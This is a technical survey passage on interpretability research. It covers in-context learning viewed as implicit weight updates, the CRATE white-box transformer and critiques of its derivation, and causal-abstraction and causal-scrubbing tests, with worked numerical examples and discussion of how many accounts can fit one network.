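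Another defence changes the kind of gradient descent instead of its speed. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with softmax attention may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product between two inputs with another measure of similarity. The softmax would then not have to be removed, though this again changes what "gradient descent" means.

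### A weight change for every prompt

Dherin and colleagues take a more general approach. They prove that adding context to a prompt always has the same effect as a certain change to the weights of the next layer. Let a be an attention layer's output for some token without the context, and a + d its output with the context. The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. To get the same result from a alone, one needs a matrix M such that

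(W + M)a = W(a + d), or Ma = Wd.

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², one solution is M = Wd aᵀ/‖a‖². Therefore

W(a + d) = (W + Wd aᵀ/‖a‖²)a,

provided that a is not zero. M has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, here aᵀ.

For example, let W have rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and let a = (1, 2) and d = (3, −1). With the context, the input is a + d = (4, 1), and multiplying it by W gives (8, 5). Since Wd = (6, 2) and ‖a‖² = 5, M has rows (1.2, 2.4) and (0.4, 0.8). W + M then has rows (3.2, 2.4) and (1.4, 1.8). Multiplying a by W + M gives (3.2 + 4.8, 1.4 + 3.6) = (8, 5), the same output as W gives with the context.

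The derivation does not depend on training. It works for any W, any d and any non-zero a, including those of a network with random weights, as Dherin and colleagues state. The attention layer could also be a recurrent network or anything else whose output depends on context. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem further. Extending the theorem to more networks makes it less useful for explaining what distinguishes those that learn in context.

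The weight change isn't unique either. In the example, the matrix with rows (6, 0) and (2, 0) also turns a into (6, 2), so adding it to W gives the right output too. Dherin and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. This is a reasonable convention, but no observation of the network's output could favour it over the others.

Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of successive context tokens as gradient descent, because each added token changes the implied weights a little. But any sequence of changes can be written this way. If a number goes from 5 to 9 and then to 2, the first change is a gradient step on the loss −4w and the second a step on 7w, both with learning rate 1. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this and say the gradient is of interest because it contains how much each token changes the attention output. They show that for linear attention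 with specially chosen weights, the gradient becomes that of an ordinary regression loss, which again proves that suitable weights exist.

### What the authors gain from the identity

Dherin and colleagues call the weight changes implicit because the hardware never computes them and the theorem establishes only that the outputs agree. They argue that the description is still useful because it connects in-context learning with methods for editing models. One method inserts a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to a feed-forward layer, and another steers a model by adding a vector to its internal state. With residual connections, the theorem needs both kinds of change, a matrix for the weights and a vector for the final bias. However, the vector is d itself, so part of the context's effect reappears in its original form.

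One of their experiments checks only the derivation and the computer's arithmetic. In a 10-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs with context matched those with changed weights to about one part in a million, but an untrained network should pass this test too. In a second experiment, the implied weight changes lowered the test loss much as finetuning on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. The identity doesn't guarantee that result, so the result is evidence about the trained network. A network with random weights would be a useful control, as it was for Deutch and colleagues.

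A third experiment compared attention with a recurrent network. As the context grew, the weight change caused by each new token shrank towards zero for attention but stayed erratic for the recurrent network. Dherin and colleagues take this to explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But the size of each change is the change in Wd divided by the length of a, which can be measured without any reference to learning. Softmax attention also averages over tokens, so each new token tends to matter less as the context grows, whether or not the network has learned anything.

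The weight change also depends on the token being processed, whereas finetuning produces one set of weights for all inputs. In the numerical example, M sends the vector (2, −1) to zero because that vector is perpendicular to a. The weight change would therefore have no effect on a token with that attention output, even if the real context would have changed the token's output a great deal. Dherin and colleagues recognise this problem and fit a single weight change to as many as 100 different queries. In a one-layer network trained on regression, this fixed change also worked better on new queries as they fitted it to more queries. Because this test could have failed, its result is better evidence of how a network uses its context than the exact identity is.

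### Attention over the training data

An older identity runs in the opposite direction and turns learned weights into attention. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) rewrites a linear layer trained by gradient descent as a memory, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values, and traces the mathematics to work from 1964. Dai and colleagues started from this result and reversed it, interpreting attention as gradient descent. The reversal does not always hold, because gradient updates are only some of the possible sums of key-value products.

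Irie and colleagues used the identity to trace predictions back to training examples. They trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and recorded every input to every linear layer, 384,000 per layer. For each test image, they computed the attention weights, which are the dot products of the image's vectors with the recorded inputs, and added them up by the digit in the training image. When the network classified an image correctly, the digit with the largest total was the right one in 75% of cases at the first layer and 85% at the last. When it made a mistake, the digit with the largest total at the last layer was the network's wrong answer in 60% of cases and the true digit in 21%.

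These numbers depend on the particular trained network and can't be derived from the identity alone. Irie and colleagues compute them from the attention weights only, leaving out the error signals, which determine what each training example contributes to the output. The totals therefore correlate with the predictions without fully explaining them. The method also can't be applied to a finished model without a record of its whole training run.

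In a further experiment, a network trained on digits reached 97% accuracy on them, but this fell to 45% after further training on pictures of clothing. In the attention form, each layer still stores every digit example, and "nothing is forgotten", as Irie and colleagues put it. Leaving the clothing examples out of the sum in each layer would restore the earlier weights and the earlier accuracy. When the network is used, however, the digit images also activate the clothing examples, and it gets many of the digits wrong. The layers therefore remember the digits in the sense that they store the examples, but only the accuracy figures show how well the network can still classify them.

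## 2023 to 2024: a transformer derived from an objective

The accounts so far describe layers that engineers had designed for other reasons. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, instead began with a quantity that a good representation should improve, derived an optimisation step that improves it, and used that step as the layer. The resulting network, CRATE, closely resembles a transformer, and the account of what its layers compute should be true by construction. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, checked whether the layers behave as derived and found that the attention step, taken alone, worsens the quantity it was meant to improve.

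### The objective

CRATE classifies images, and its tokens are small patches of an image. Let Z be a matrix with one column for each of N tokens, each with d entries. The coding rate estimates how much storage the tokens need at a precision ε, treating them as draws from a Gaussian distribution:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/Nε²) ZᵀZ).

The coding rate is a sum over directions. Each direction contributes ½ log(1 + a), where a is the squared spread of the tokens along that direction, suitably scaled. The rate is therefore lower for tokens that lie close to a line or a plane than for tokens scattered in every direction.

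Yu and colleagues want the tokens to settle near K low-dimensional subspaces. The p columns of a matrix Uₖ span the k-th subspace, and UₖᵀZ holds the tokens' coordinates within it. The compression term adds up the coding rates inside the subspaces, with p in place of d:

Rᶜ(Z) = R(U₁ᵀZ) + R(U₂ᵀZ) + … + R(U_KᵀZ).

The full objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀,

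where ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of Z and λ sets how much they matter. A high score requires tokens that are spread out overall, compact within each subspace, and mostly zero.

Each CRATE layer has two steps. The first, an attention step, is meant to lower Rᶜ by gradient descent. The second replaces the feed-forward layer. It makes the tokens sparser with one iteration of ISTA, a standard algorithm, and ends in a ReLU. Each layer learns its own subspaces through ordinary training on labelled images. The objective shapes the architecture but is not part of the training loss, so training does not directly optimize any layer to improve it.

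### From the gradient to attention

Write γ for p/(Nε²) and Aₖ for the table of dot products between the tokens' coordinates in subspace k. The exact gradient of the compression term is

∇Rᶜ = γ Σ UₖUₖᵀZ (I + γAₖ)⁻¹.

Computing the inverse is expensive, so Yu and colleagues replace it with the first two terms of its series, I − γAₖ. A descent step of size α then becomes

Z − αγ Σ UₖUₖᵀZ + αγ² Σ UₖUₖᵀZAₖ.

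The last term looks like attention because it mixes tokens according to their dot products. Replacing Aₖ with softmax(Aₖ) gives it the form of softmax attention. Each subspace acts as a head, and the same matrix Uₖᵀ produces the query, key and value.

The middle term comes from the first-order part of the expansion. When the subspaces together fill the whole space, it equals αγZ, so it shrinks every token by the same factor. Yu and colleagues keep this shrinkage in their derivation but omit it from the layer they build, which is Z plus the attention term. Hu and colleagues identify this omission as the fault.

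The logarithm's expansion shows why it matters. For a direction with scaled spread a,

log(1 + a) ≈ a − a²/2.

The slope of log(1 + a) is 1/(1 + a), which is always positive, so gradient descent always reduces a. The second-order term of its Taylor expansion, −a²/2, has slope −a. Gradient descent on that term alone increases a, which raises the coding rate.

Keeping the first-order term helps only when a is small, because the first- and second-order terms together have slope 1 − a, which turns negative once a exceeds 1. The approximation also lies below the true logarithm, so lowering it does not necessarily lower the coding rate. A single token with one entry z illustrates each stage. With γ and α both 1, its coding rate is ½ log(1 + z²), so a step compresses the token only if it brings z closer to zero.

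| Update | Starting from z = 0.5 | Starting from z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Both terms of the expansion | 0.125 | 8 |
| First-order term dropped | 0.625 | 10 |
| First-order term dropped, softmax added | 1 | 4 |

### The attention-only experiment

Hu and colleagues tested the step without the sparsification steps. They stacked 12 attention layers with random orthonormal subspaces, a width of 384 and six heads, set both α and γ to 1, and fed in 196 tokens drawn from a Gaussian distribution. They measured the coding rate before and after each layer, using that layer's subspaces. The rate was higher after every layer than before it, and it generally kept rising with depth.

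They then repeated the experiment with each stage of the derivation. The exact gradient lowered the coding rate across the layers. The two-term expansion raised it, as did the second-order term alone, with or without the softmax. Restoring the dropped term would therefore not have fixed the layer in this setting, because the expansion raised the coding rate even with both terms. If the tokens' entries had variance 1, *a* would range from about 36 to 484, far above the limit of 1.

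The experiment also leaves out normalisation, which both teams include in their trained networks. In CRATE, a normalisation layer comes between the attention step and the sparsification step, so scaling all tokens by the same factor has no effect on later layers. Dropping the shrinkage rescales the tokens in this way. Apart from this scaling, the layer that Yu and colleagues built is the same as their derived step for some choice of step size.

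Two tokens, (3, 1) and (3, −1), illustrate the difference. With one subspace that fills the plane and γ = 1, their coding rate is 2.02. The attention step turns them into roughly (6, 1.76) and (6, −1.76) and raises the rate to 3.13. With the tokens rescaled to length 1 before each measurement, the rate instead falls slightly, from 0.606 to 0.596. The step lengthens the tokens and brings their directions closer together, so it compresses them only if length is ignored. Length counts in the published objective, so the criticism of the derivation stands, but it is less clear that the error harms a trained network.

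### Measurements in trained networks

Yu and colleagues had used 1,000 ImageNet images to measure Rᶜ after each layer's attention step and the share of nonzero entries after each sparsification step in their trained networks. In a 13-million-parameter model, both measures usually fell from layer to layer, but the share of nonzero entries rose at the last layer. Other model sizes behaved similarly. An untrained network reduced both measures much less effectively, so the pattern depends partly on training.

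These measurements are more direct evidence about the mechanism than accuracy is. However, the change in Rᶜ from one attention step to the next includes the effect of the sparsification step between them. The measurements are therefore consistent with an attention step that raises Rᶜ and a sparsification step that lowers it by more. Hu and colleagues' before-and-after comparison avoids this problem, but it used random weights.

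CRATE's accuracy on ImageNet was respectable for such a constrained design. With 22.8 million parameters it reached 70.8%, compared with 72.4% for a standard vision transformer (ViT) of about the same size. Enlarging CRATE to 77.6 million parameters raised its accuracy only to 71.3%, slightly below the 71.5% of a ViT with 5.7 million. The two were closer after further training on smaller image collections. On CIFAR-10, for example, CRATE reached 96.8% and ViT 97.2%.

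The network behind these figures departs from the derivation in a second way. In the derived step, the matrices Uₖ map each head's result back to the full space, but Yu and colleagues replaced them with a separate learned matrix. When they restored the derived matrices, ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.8% to 63.3%.

### Variants closer to and further from the objective

Hu and colleagues built competing variants from these departures. CRATE-C follows the derivation literally and restores the dropped term. CRATE-N subtracts the attention term instead of adding it, so that the step should lower the coding rate. CRATE-T transposes the output matrix, a change with no basis in the objective. They trained all the variants from scratch with the same settings, using 12 layers and a width of 384.

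| Version | Output matrix | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Derived | 3.94 million | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| CRATE-N | Derived, with the sign reversed | 3.94 million | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| CRATE-Fix | Random and never trained | 3.94 million | 80.73% | not given |
| CRATE-Identity | Identity matrix | 3.94 million | 83.18% | not given |
| CRATE-T | Derived, then transposed | 3.94 million | 85.49% | 60.59% |
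| CRATE | Learned separately | 5.71 million | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Correcting the sign raised accuracy by 4.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.71 on CIFAR-100, with no extra parameters. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that following the objective more faithfully helps, but the other variants weaken that interpretation. A fixed random output matrix no longer follows from the objective, yet it recovers most of the gain on CIFAR-10, and the identity matrix does better than the corrected sign. The derived output matrix may be a poor choice that almost any change would improve.

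CRATE-T nearly matches the original CRATE without the original's additional parameters, so CRATE's lead over CRATE-C does not come mainly from size. Hu and colleagues list as a limitation that their more faithful version performs worse than this simple manipulation. They report one accuracy per variant, which matters little for gaps of several points but more for the 1.18-point gap between CRATE-T and CRATE.

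The comparison can't show which sign the original CRATE uses. Because its output matrix is learned freely, training can reverse the sign by flipping the sign of every entry in that matrix, much as the surrounding weights could compensate when Liu and colleagues reversed the gradient step in test-time training layers. With the derived subspaces in its output matrix, CRATE would be the same as CRATE-C, and with the negatives of those subspaces it would be the same as CRATE-N up to scale. The derivation therefore doesn't determine whether a trained CRATE layer compresses its tokens, so this has to be measured. A sign-reversed CRATE-T would be a useful further variant because its output matrix is tied to its input matrix, so training could not undo the reversal in this way.

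### Evidence that the objective still matters

The whole network does better on the objective than its attention step does. Hu and colleagues measured λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ − R, the objective with its sign reversed so that lower is better, after each layer of the four main variants on CIFAR images. At random initial weights, this value fell almost steadily over the first nine layers, then rose over the last three. The early fall is what one would expect if the layers were optimising the objective.

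But CRATE-C and CRATE-N show the same pattern even though their attention steps have opposite signs, so the attention step is unlikely to be the main cause. Hu and colleagues suspect the ReLU in the sparsification step, which lowers ‖Z‖₀ directly and may also reduce the spread of the tokens.

Training then raised the measure at nearly every layer. The suggested explanation is that the initial network compresses too much and discards useful information, which training has to restore. This seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that training made their networks better at compressing. But the two results may be compatible, because training can raise a measure at every layer and still make it fall more steeply from one layer to the next. Yu and colleagues looked at how Rᶜ and sparsity change from layer to layer on ImageNet, while Hu and colleagues tracked the level of a combined measure,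 which also includes R, on smaller images.

Hu and colleagues also asked whether the measure predicts how well a network generalises. They trained 64 models on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, learning rate, width, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and variant. They trained each model until its loss fell to 0.01, and compared the measure, averaged over layers, with the gap between validation loss and training loss.

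Kendall's rank correlation between the measure and the gap, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.445 at width 384 and 0.407 at width 768. A value of 0.445 means that, ignoring ties, the model with the lower measure had the smaller gap in about 72% of pairs. No other measure tested had a higher overall correlation at either width. The next highest at width 384, a measure based on how confidently a model separates the classes, reached 0.415. Among models that differed only in variant, the correlation was 0.714 at width 384 but 0.375 at width 768, where a measure of the flatness of the loss reached 0.573.

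Hu and colleagues tested directly whether lowering the measure improves generalisation, which correlation across trained models doesn't show. They added the last layer's measure to the training loss, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.74 points for CRATE-C, 0.39 for CRATE-N, 0.12 for CRATE and 0.03 for CRATE-T. Applying the penalty to a randomly chosen layer at each step lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points. The objective seems somewhat predictive of which networks generalise, but optimising it further brings little benefit. The measure is also not properly defined for a standard transformer, because its queries, keys and values come from different matrices.

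### Successors

Later researchers have mostly changed the derivation instead of defending the original step. Wen, Huang and Li (2025), in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention*, cite the sign problem and handle it with a learned step size that can be positive or negative. Their attention layer forms a small set of representative tokens, contracts them, and broadcasts the contraction to all the others. Training sets the sign, so a layer can compress or decompress as needed. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the account harder to refute because the derivation no longer predicts which of the two a given layer will do.

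Wen and colleagues therefore measured how much each layer compressed the tokens. In nearly all their models, the later half of the layers compressed the tokens while early layers decompressed them, which they call a "known unknown". Models with a lower compression term at the last layer were more accurate on ImageNet. The relation disappeared when they rescaled the tokens to length 1 before measuring, so it depended on the tokens' length.

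They also tested the account more directly with an ablation, training networks that differed only in the attention layer. One of these networks used their own layer without the contraction, the step that is supposed to compress.

| Attention layer | Tiny model, ImageNet accuracy | Small model, ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE's attention | 64.7% | 72.1% |
| Representatives, with contraction | 63.2% | 71.4% |
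| Representatives, without contraction | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Token statistics | 61.2% | 68.5% |

Removing the contraction raised accuracy by 0.6 and 0.4 points. These differences are too small to show that contraction is harmful, but they are no evidence that the network needs it. Without contraction, the layer still mixes tokens through the representatives, and this mixing may be more useful than the contraction.

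The token-statistics layer in the last row comes from *Token Statistics Transformer* (2024), which shares several authors with CRATE. Its derivation starts from a different form of the rate-reduction objective and relies on an upper bound on the coding rate. This bound is safer to minimise than the lower bound behind CRATE's attention, because the coding rate can never exceed it. The layer rescales each coordinate according to the tokens' average squared value along that coordinate. It computes no similarities between pairs of tokens, so the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, however, it was the least accurate of the four layers.

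*Structured Token Statistics Transformer* (2026) tightens that bound by also tracking how small groups of coordinates vary together. In single runs, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 86.42% to 86.81% and perplexity on a small text collection fell from 326 to 319, but training took longer. With only single runs, gains this small could be due to chance.

CRATE's original account also remains in use. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents the same two-step design and reports that each layer "consistently decreases" the compression and sparsity measures. This is a stronger claim than the 2023 finding of improvement in most cases. Measuring once per layer still can't separate the effect of attention from that of sparsification. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) may offer a cleaner test. It uses another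 optimisation method, ADMM, to derive a network made only of attention modules, so no separate sparsification layer could cause a fall in the coding rate.

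## 2021 to 2026: interventions inside trained networks, and accounts that fit equally well

Hu and colleagues tested CRATE's derivation by measuring the tokens before and after each attention step. This shows what a layer does to its input, but not whether later layers use the result. From 2021, researchers developed tests for this in which they change a chosen value inside a trained network and check whether the output changes as an account of the network predicts.

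### Same function, different steps

Two programs can return the same sum of three numbers for every input but compute different intermediate values. Suppose one computes x + y and then adds z, while the other computes y + z and then adds x. For the input (1, 2, 3), the intermediate value is 3 in the first program and 5 in the second.

Cognitive scientists faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s because they could observe people's answers but not the steps behind them. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Computation and Cognition*, distinguishes weak equivalence, in which two processes give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strong equivalence, in which they also go through the same intermediate states. He describes indirect evidence about those states, such as what people report when they think aloud, although they miss some states and make others up afterwards. Reaction times are also evidence,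 because they can indicate how the work grows with the difficulty of the problem. Fu and colleagues used evidence of this second kind when they compared how fast a transformer's error falls from layer to layer with how fast two algorithms converge.

Psychologists disagreed about whether people store visual images as something like pictures or as abstract statements. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that nobody can test a claim about a representation without also specifying the processes that operate on it, and that many combinations of representation and process predict identical behaviour. Suppose that, in one theory, people store an item as r and apply a process P to it. We can easily construct a rival theory in which they store f(r), where f is any reversible recoding, and use a process that undoes f, applies P and then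 applies f again, so the two theories predict the same answers.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusions. Anderson allowed that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, and he made an exception for decisive physiological data. The equivalent data are easy to get for a neural network, since an investigator can record and change every internal value.

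### Swapping an internal value

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues explain their method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Suppose that, on one account, a certain location in the network holds x + y. The investigator runs the network on (4, 5, 8) and records the value at that location. During a second run, on (1, 2, 3), the investigator overwrites the location with the recorded value and lets the run finish. This is an *interchange intervention*. If the account is right, the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

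| What the location holds | Output for (1, 2, 3) after a swap from (4, 5, 8) | After a swap from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 14 | 12 |
| z | 11 | 9 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

The last column uses the numbers from Geiger and colleagues' illustration, for which the first two accounts make the same prediction. Geiger and colleagues' criterion avoids such coincidences by requiring agreement for every pair of inputs. On realistic tasks, however, researchers can test only a sample of pairs, so the result can depend on which pairs they choose.

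The criterion comes from the theory of *causal abstraction*. The researcher writes the account as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each from the others, and matches each variable to its own group of neurons. The model is an abstraction of the network if setting a variable always has the same effect on the output as setting the matching neurons. For the variable S = x + y and the location L, this means

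C(a; S ← a′) = N(a; L ← a′) for all inputs a and a′,

where C is the causal model, N is the network, and the arrow means that the value comes from the run on a′. When a′ equals a, the swap changes nothing and the equation says only that the two give the same output. All the other pairs are demands that go beyond equal outputs.

Causal abstraction is also a stricter test than a probe, which is a small separate model trained to read some quantity from a network's internal vectors. A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues compared the two methods on BERT, an early transformer, which they trained to judge whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". BERT was right on 88.5% of new pairs, while an LSTM, a recurrent network, was right on 46.3%. They tested whether BERT first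 computes how matching phrases relate and then combines the results, following the branches of a tree. Probes found the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

For each branch and each candidate location, the researchers made swaps between all ordered pairs of 1,000 sentence pairs, then looked for the largest subset in which every swap had the predicted result. These subsets were sizeable for almost every branch in BERT but much smaller in the LSTM. This supports the account for parts of the tree, but it doesn't show that BERT runs the whole tree at once, since each test concerned one branch. The subsets were also chosen for agreement with the predictions, and a subset could qualify with as few as one swap that should change the answer.

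Failed swaps can also be hard to interpret because, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out, researchers who test the wrong locations may miss structure that is there. Networks often spread one quantity over many neurons, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also allows distributed swaps. The investigator uses a reversible mapping to convert the neurons' values into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and converts the result back. Researchers usually report how often the network then gives the predicted answer, a score called interchange intervention accuracy.

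### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan and colleagues, 2022) tests an account of a network by replacing its internal values with values from other inputs. It makes every swap that should be harmless if the account is right, and checks whether the network still performs as well. Suppose a network computes x + y + z, and the account is that one location holds x + y. When the input is (1, 2, 3), the method can use that location's value from (0, 3, 8), because 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, and the output should stay at 6. If the location actually held y + z, the output would become 12. The method also replaces any value that is irrelevant under the account with its value from a random input.

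The researcher first rewrites the network in a form that gives the same outputs on the dataset, such as a sum with one term per attention head, and then states which parts of it correspond to the account being tested. The method works backwards from the output, replacing values at every step with values from other inputs, so a single run can combine values from dozens of inputs.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. According to the account, two heads check that the sequence opens with "(" and has equal numbers of both symbols, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Further claims specified where these heads get their information. The score was scaled so that 100% matched the intact model's loss and 0% matched the loss after shuffling the correct answers. The account scored 88% with the claims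 about the first two heads' sources, 84% with those about the third head's instead, and 72% with both. It is therefore roughly right but incomplete or wrong in some details, which the network's answers alone did not show.

A second test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier, they raise the probability of "B" after the next "A". In a two-layer model, the simplest account of these heads recovered only 35% of performance. Redwood Research then revised the account so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens and information could take additional routes, which raised the score to 86%. But each addition also rules out some replacements. An account in which every detail of the network matters would rule out all the harmful ones and score 100%, so the score should be interpreted alongside how much detail the account treats as important.

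A false account can also score well. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test can't show which one the network detects. Some networks also contain parts that work against the main mechanism on certain inputs, and an account that omits those parts may seem to explain more than it does. One author later wrote that the results had helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research, and that faithful explanations of models beyond toy size are probably infeasible. Another researcher replied that the published account of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up well under the same kind of test.

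### Many accounts of one small network

More than one account of a network can pass every swap. For example, a network could hold x, y and z in three neurons and add all three in the next layer. In one account, the first two neurons are the location of x + y. Swapping their values from a run on (4, 5, 8) into a run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted. In another account, the last two neurons are the location of y + z. Swapping their values between the same runs gives 1 + 5 + 8 = 14, also as predicted. Both accounts pass for every pair of inputs, although the network computes neither sum as a separate step.

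Under a reasonable reading of "abstraction", both could be true, because each pair of neurons affects the output only through its sum. On that reading, a perfect score doesn't establish the order of the steps, which was the difference between the two adding programs.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has many formulas, including "A or B, and not both" and "A without B, or B without A". When A and B are both 1, both parts of the first formula ("A or B" and "A and B") are true, while both parts of the second are false.

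They searched in two ways. In the first, they tried removing every possible set of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits (the parts left over) that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with its inputs and its activity, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In the second, they started from just two formulas and searched for neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate gates. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

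When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Among networks with at least one valid account, none had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match from the second search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

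These networks are an extreme case because XOR has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so a neuron's activity falls into a few clusters that many gates will fit. Méloux and colleagues also count two accounts as incompatible if they place the same formula in different neurons. A circuit qualifies if its outputs are right, which is the same weak standard as a performance comparison. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they passed the interventions.

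The problem seems to extend beyond logic gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The earlier layers were too large to search. Choosing the simplest account would not single one out, since several are equally sparse. They suggest requiring an account to justify everything it leaves out, or testing it against several criteria. Another option is to accept more than one account, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it.

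### Mappings that do the work themselves

Distributed swaps add another source of freedom, the mapping into new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this mapping can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
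- Different inputs produce different internal vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, some internal vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If every input produces a distinct vector, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from that vector, calculate the value the algorithm would have computed, and write it into a chosen coordinate. After the swap, the inverse mapping can pick an internal vector that makes the network produce the output the algorithm would give. This means that the mapping runs the algorithm and the network only encodes the input.

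Philosophers made a similar objection to computational theories of mind. Egan's *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science* recounts arguments by Putnam (1988) and Searle (1991) that every physical system implements every computation, which would make any computational explanation trivial.

The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and the task was to name the recipient in sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm determines whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then uses the pattern to choose the name. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. But with a non-linear mapping, the algorithm fitted models of every size, and it fitted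 perfectly even before the models were trained, when their weights were random. The theorem does not cover the models that failed the task, because it assumes a network that solves it.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the score for a linear mapping rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training, while an eight-layer non-linear mapping scored nearly 100% throughout. Allowing only linear mappings can't be a general remedy, because small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store causally relevant variables non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction in pretrained large language models, noting that nobody has yet found one that stores such a variable non-linearly.

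Restricting the mapping to linear functions also assumes part of the answer to how a network encodes information, and Sutter and colleagues ask what such tests can then teach about it. Even the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping had learned some of the task itself. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a unique account, because more than one account fits the three-neuron example even when the mapping only selects neurons.

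Another reply is to test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear mapping failed. This suggests that the perfect scores relied on memorised facts about particular names, and researchers can use the same test to reject some spurious fits. Even the non-linear mapping also failed to fit one algorithm. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, an account in which the network copies the first vector scored about 50%, or chance. Sutter and colleagues think the mapping was too small, since the network's internal vectors do seem to contain the copied information.

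### Comparing classes of accounts

Two studies from 2026 start from the premise that several accounts may fit, and look for what all of them, or all trained networks, have in common. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two accounts as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They test whether two networks share an account without identifying the account. They create variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, then check whether a network's internal vectors are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is close to 1 if this comparison can't tell the two networks apart and close to 0 if it always can.

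The test was checked on transformers built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the six designs sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. Each design had 100 variants, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same design scored high. Pairs with different sorting designs averaged 0.43, while pairs that matched a sorting design with a counting design averaged 0.01. The test can therefore use internal vectors to distinguish networks with nearly equal accuracy, at least when the right answer is known from how the networks were built.

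Average scores on the task of naming the recipient were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. The scores are weaker evidence than the hand-built case, because models in one family also share much of their design and training data, which could make their vectors alike. The method also needs a starting circuit to determine which components to alter, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that this circuit may not be unique.

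Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, compares networks trained separately on the same task. He finds the directions in a layer's vectors that vary a lot and strongly affect the output. He then checks that keeping only these directions preserves performance and that removing them reduces it to near chance. He calls the directions that pass both tests a core.

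Schiffman compared three small transformers trained to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, and each had a three-dimensional core that pointed in a nearly unrelated direction from the others. Yet the cores' contents correlated at about 0.99 after a change of coordinates. Schiffman also fitted a matrix A to the way each core changes from one token to the next. If a second network's coordinates are z′ = Bz, its matrix is BAB⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as A. The eigenvalues in all three networks closely matched those of the process.

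This invariant does not change under the coordinate changes that make individual weights uninformative. However, the task may explain much of the agreement, because any good predictor of this process has to distinguish the four states, and four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted. Two networks could also share such a core and still compute it by different steps.

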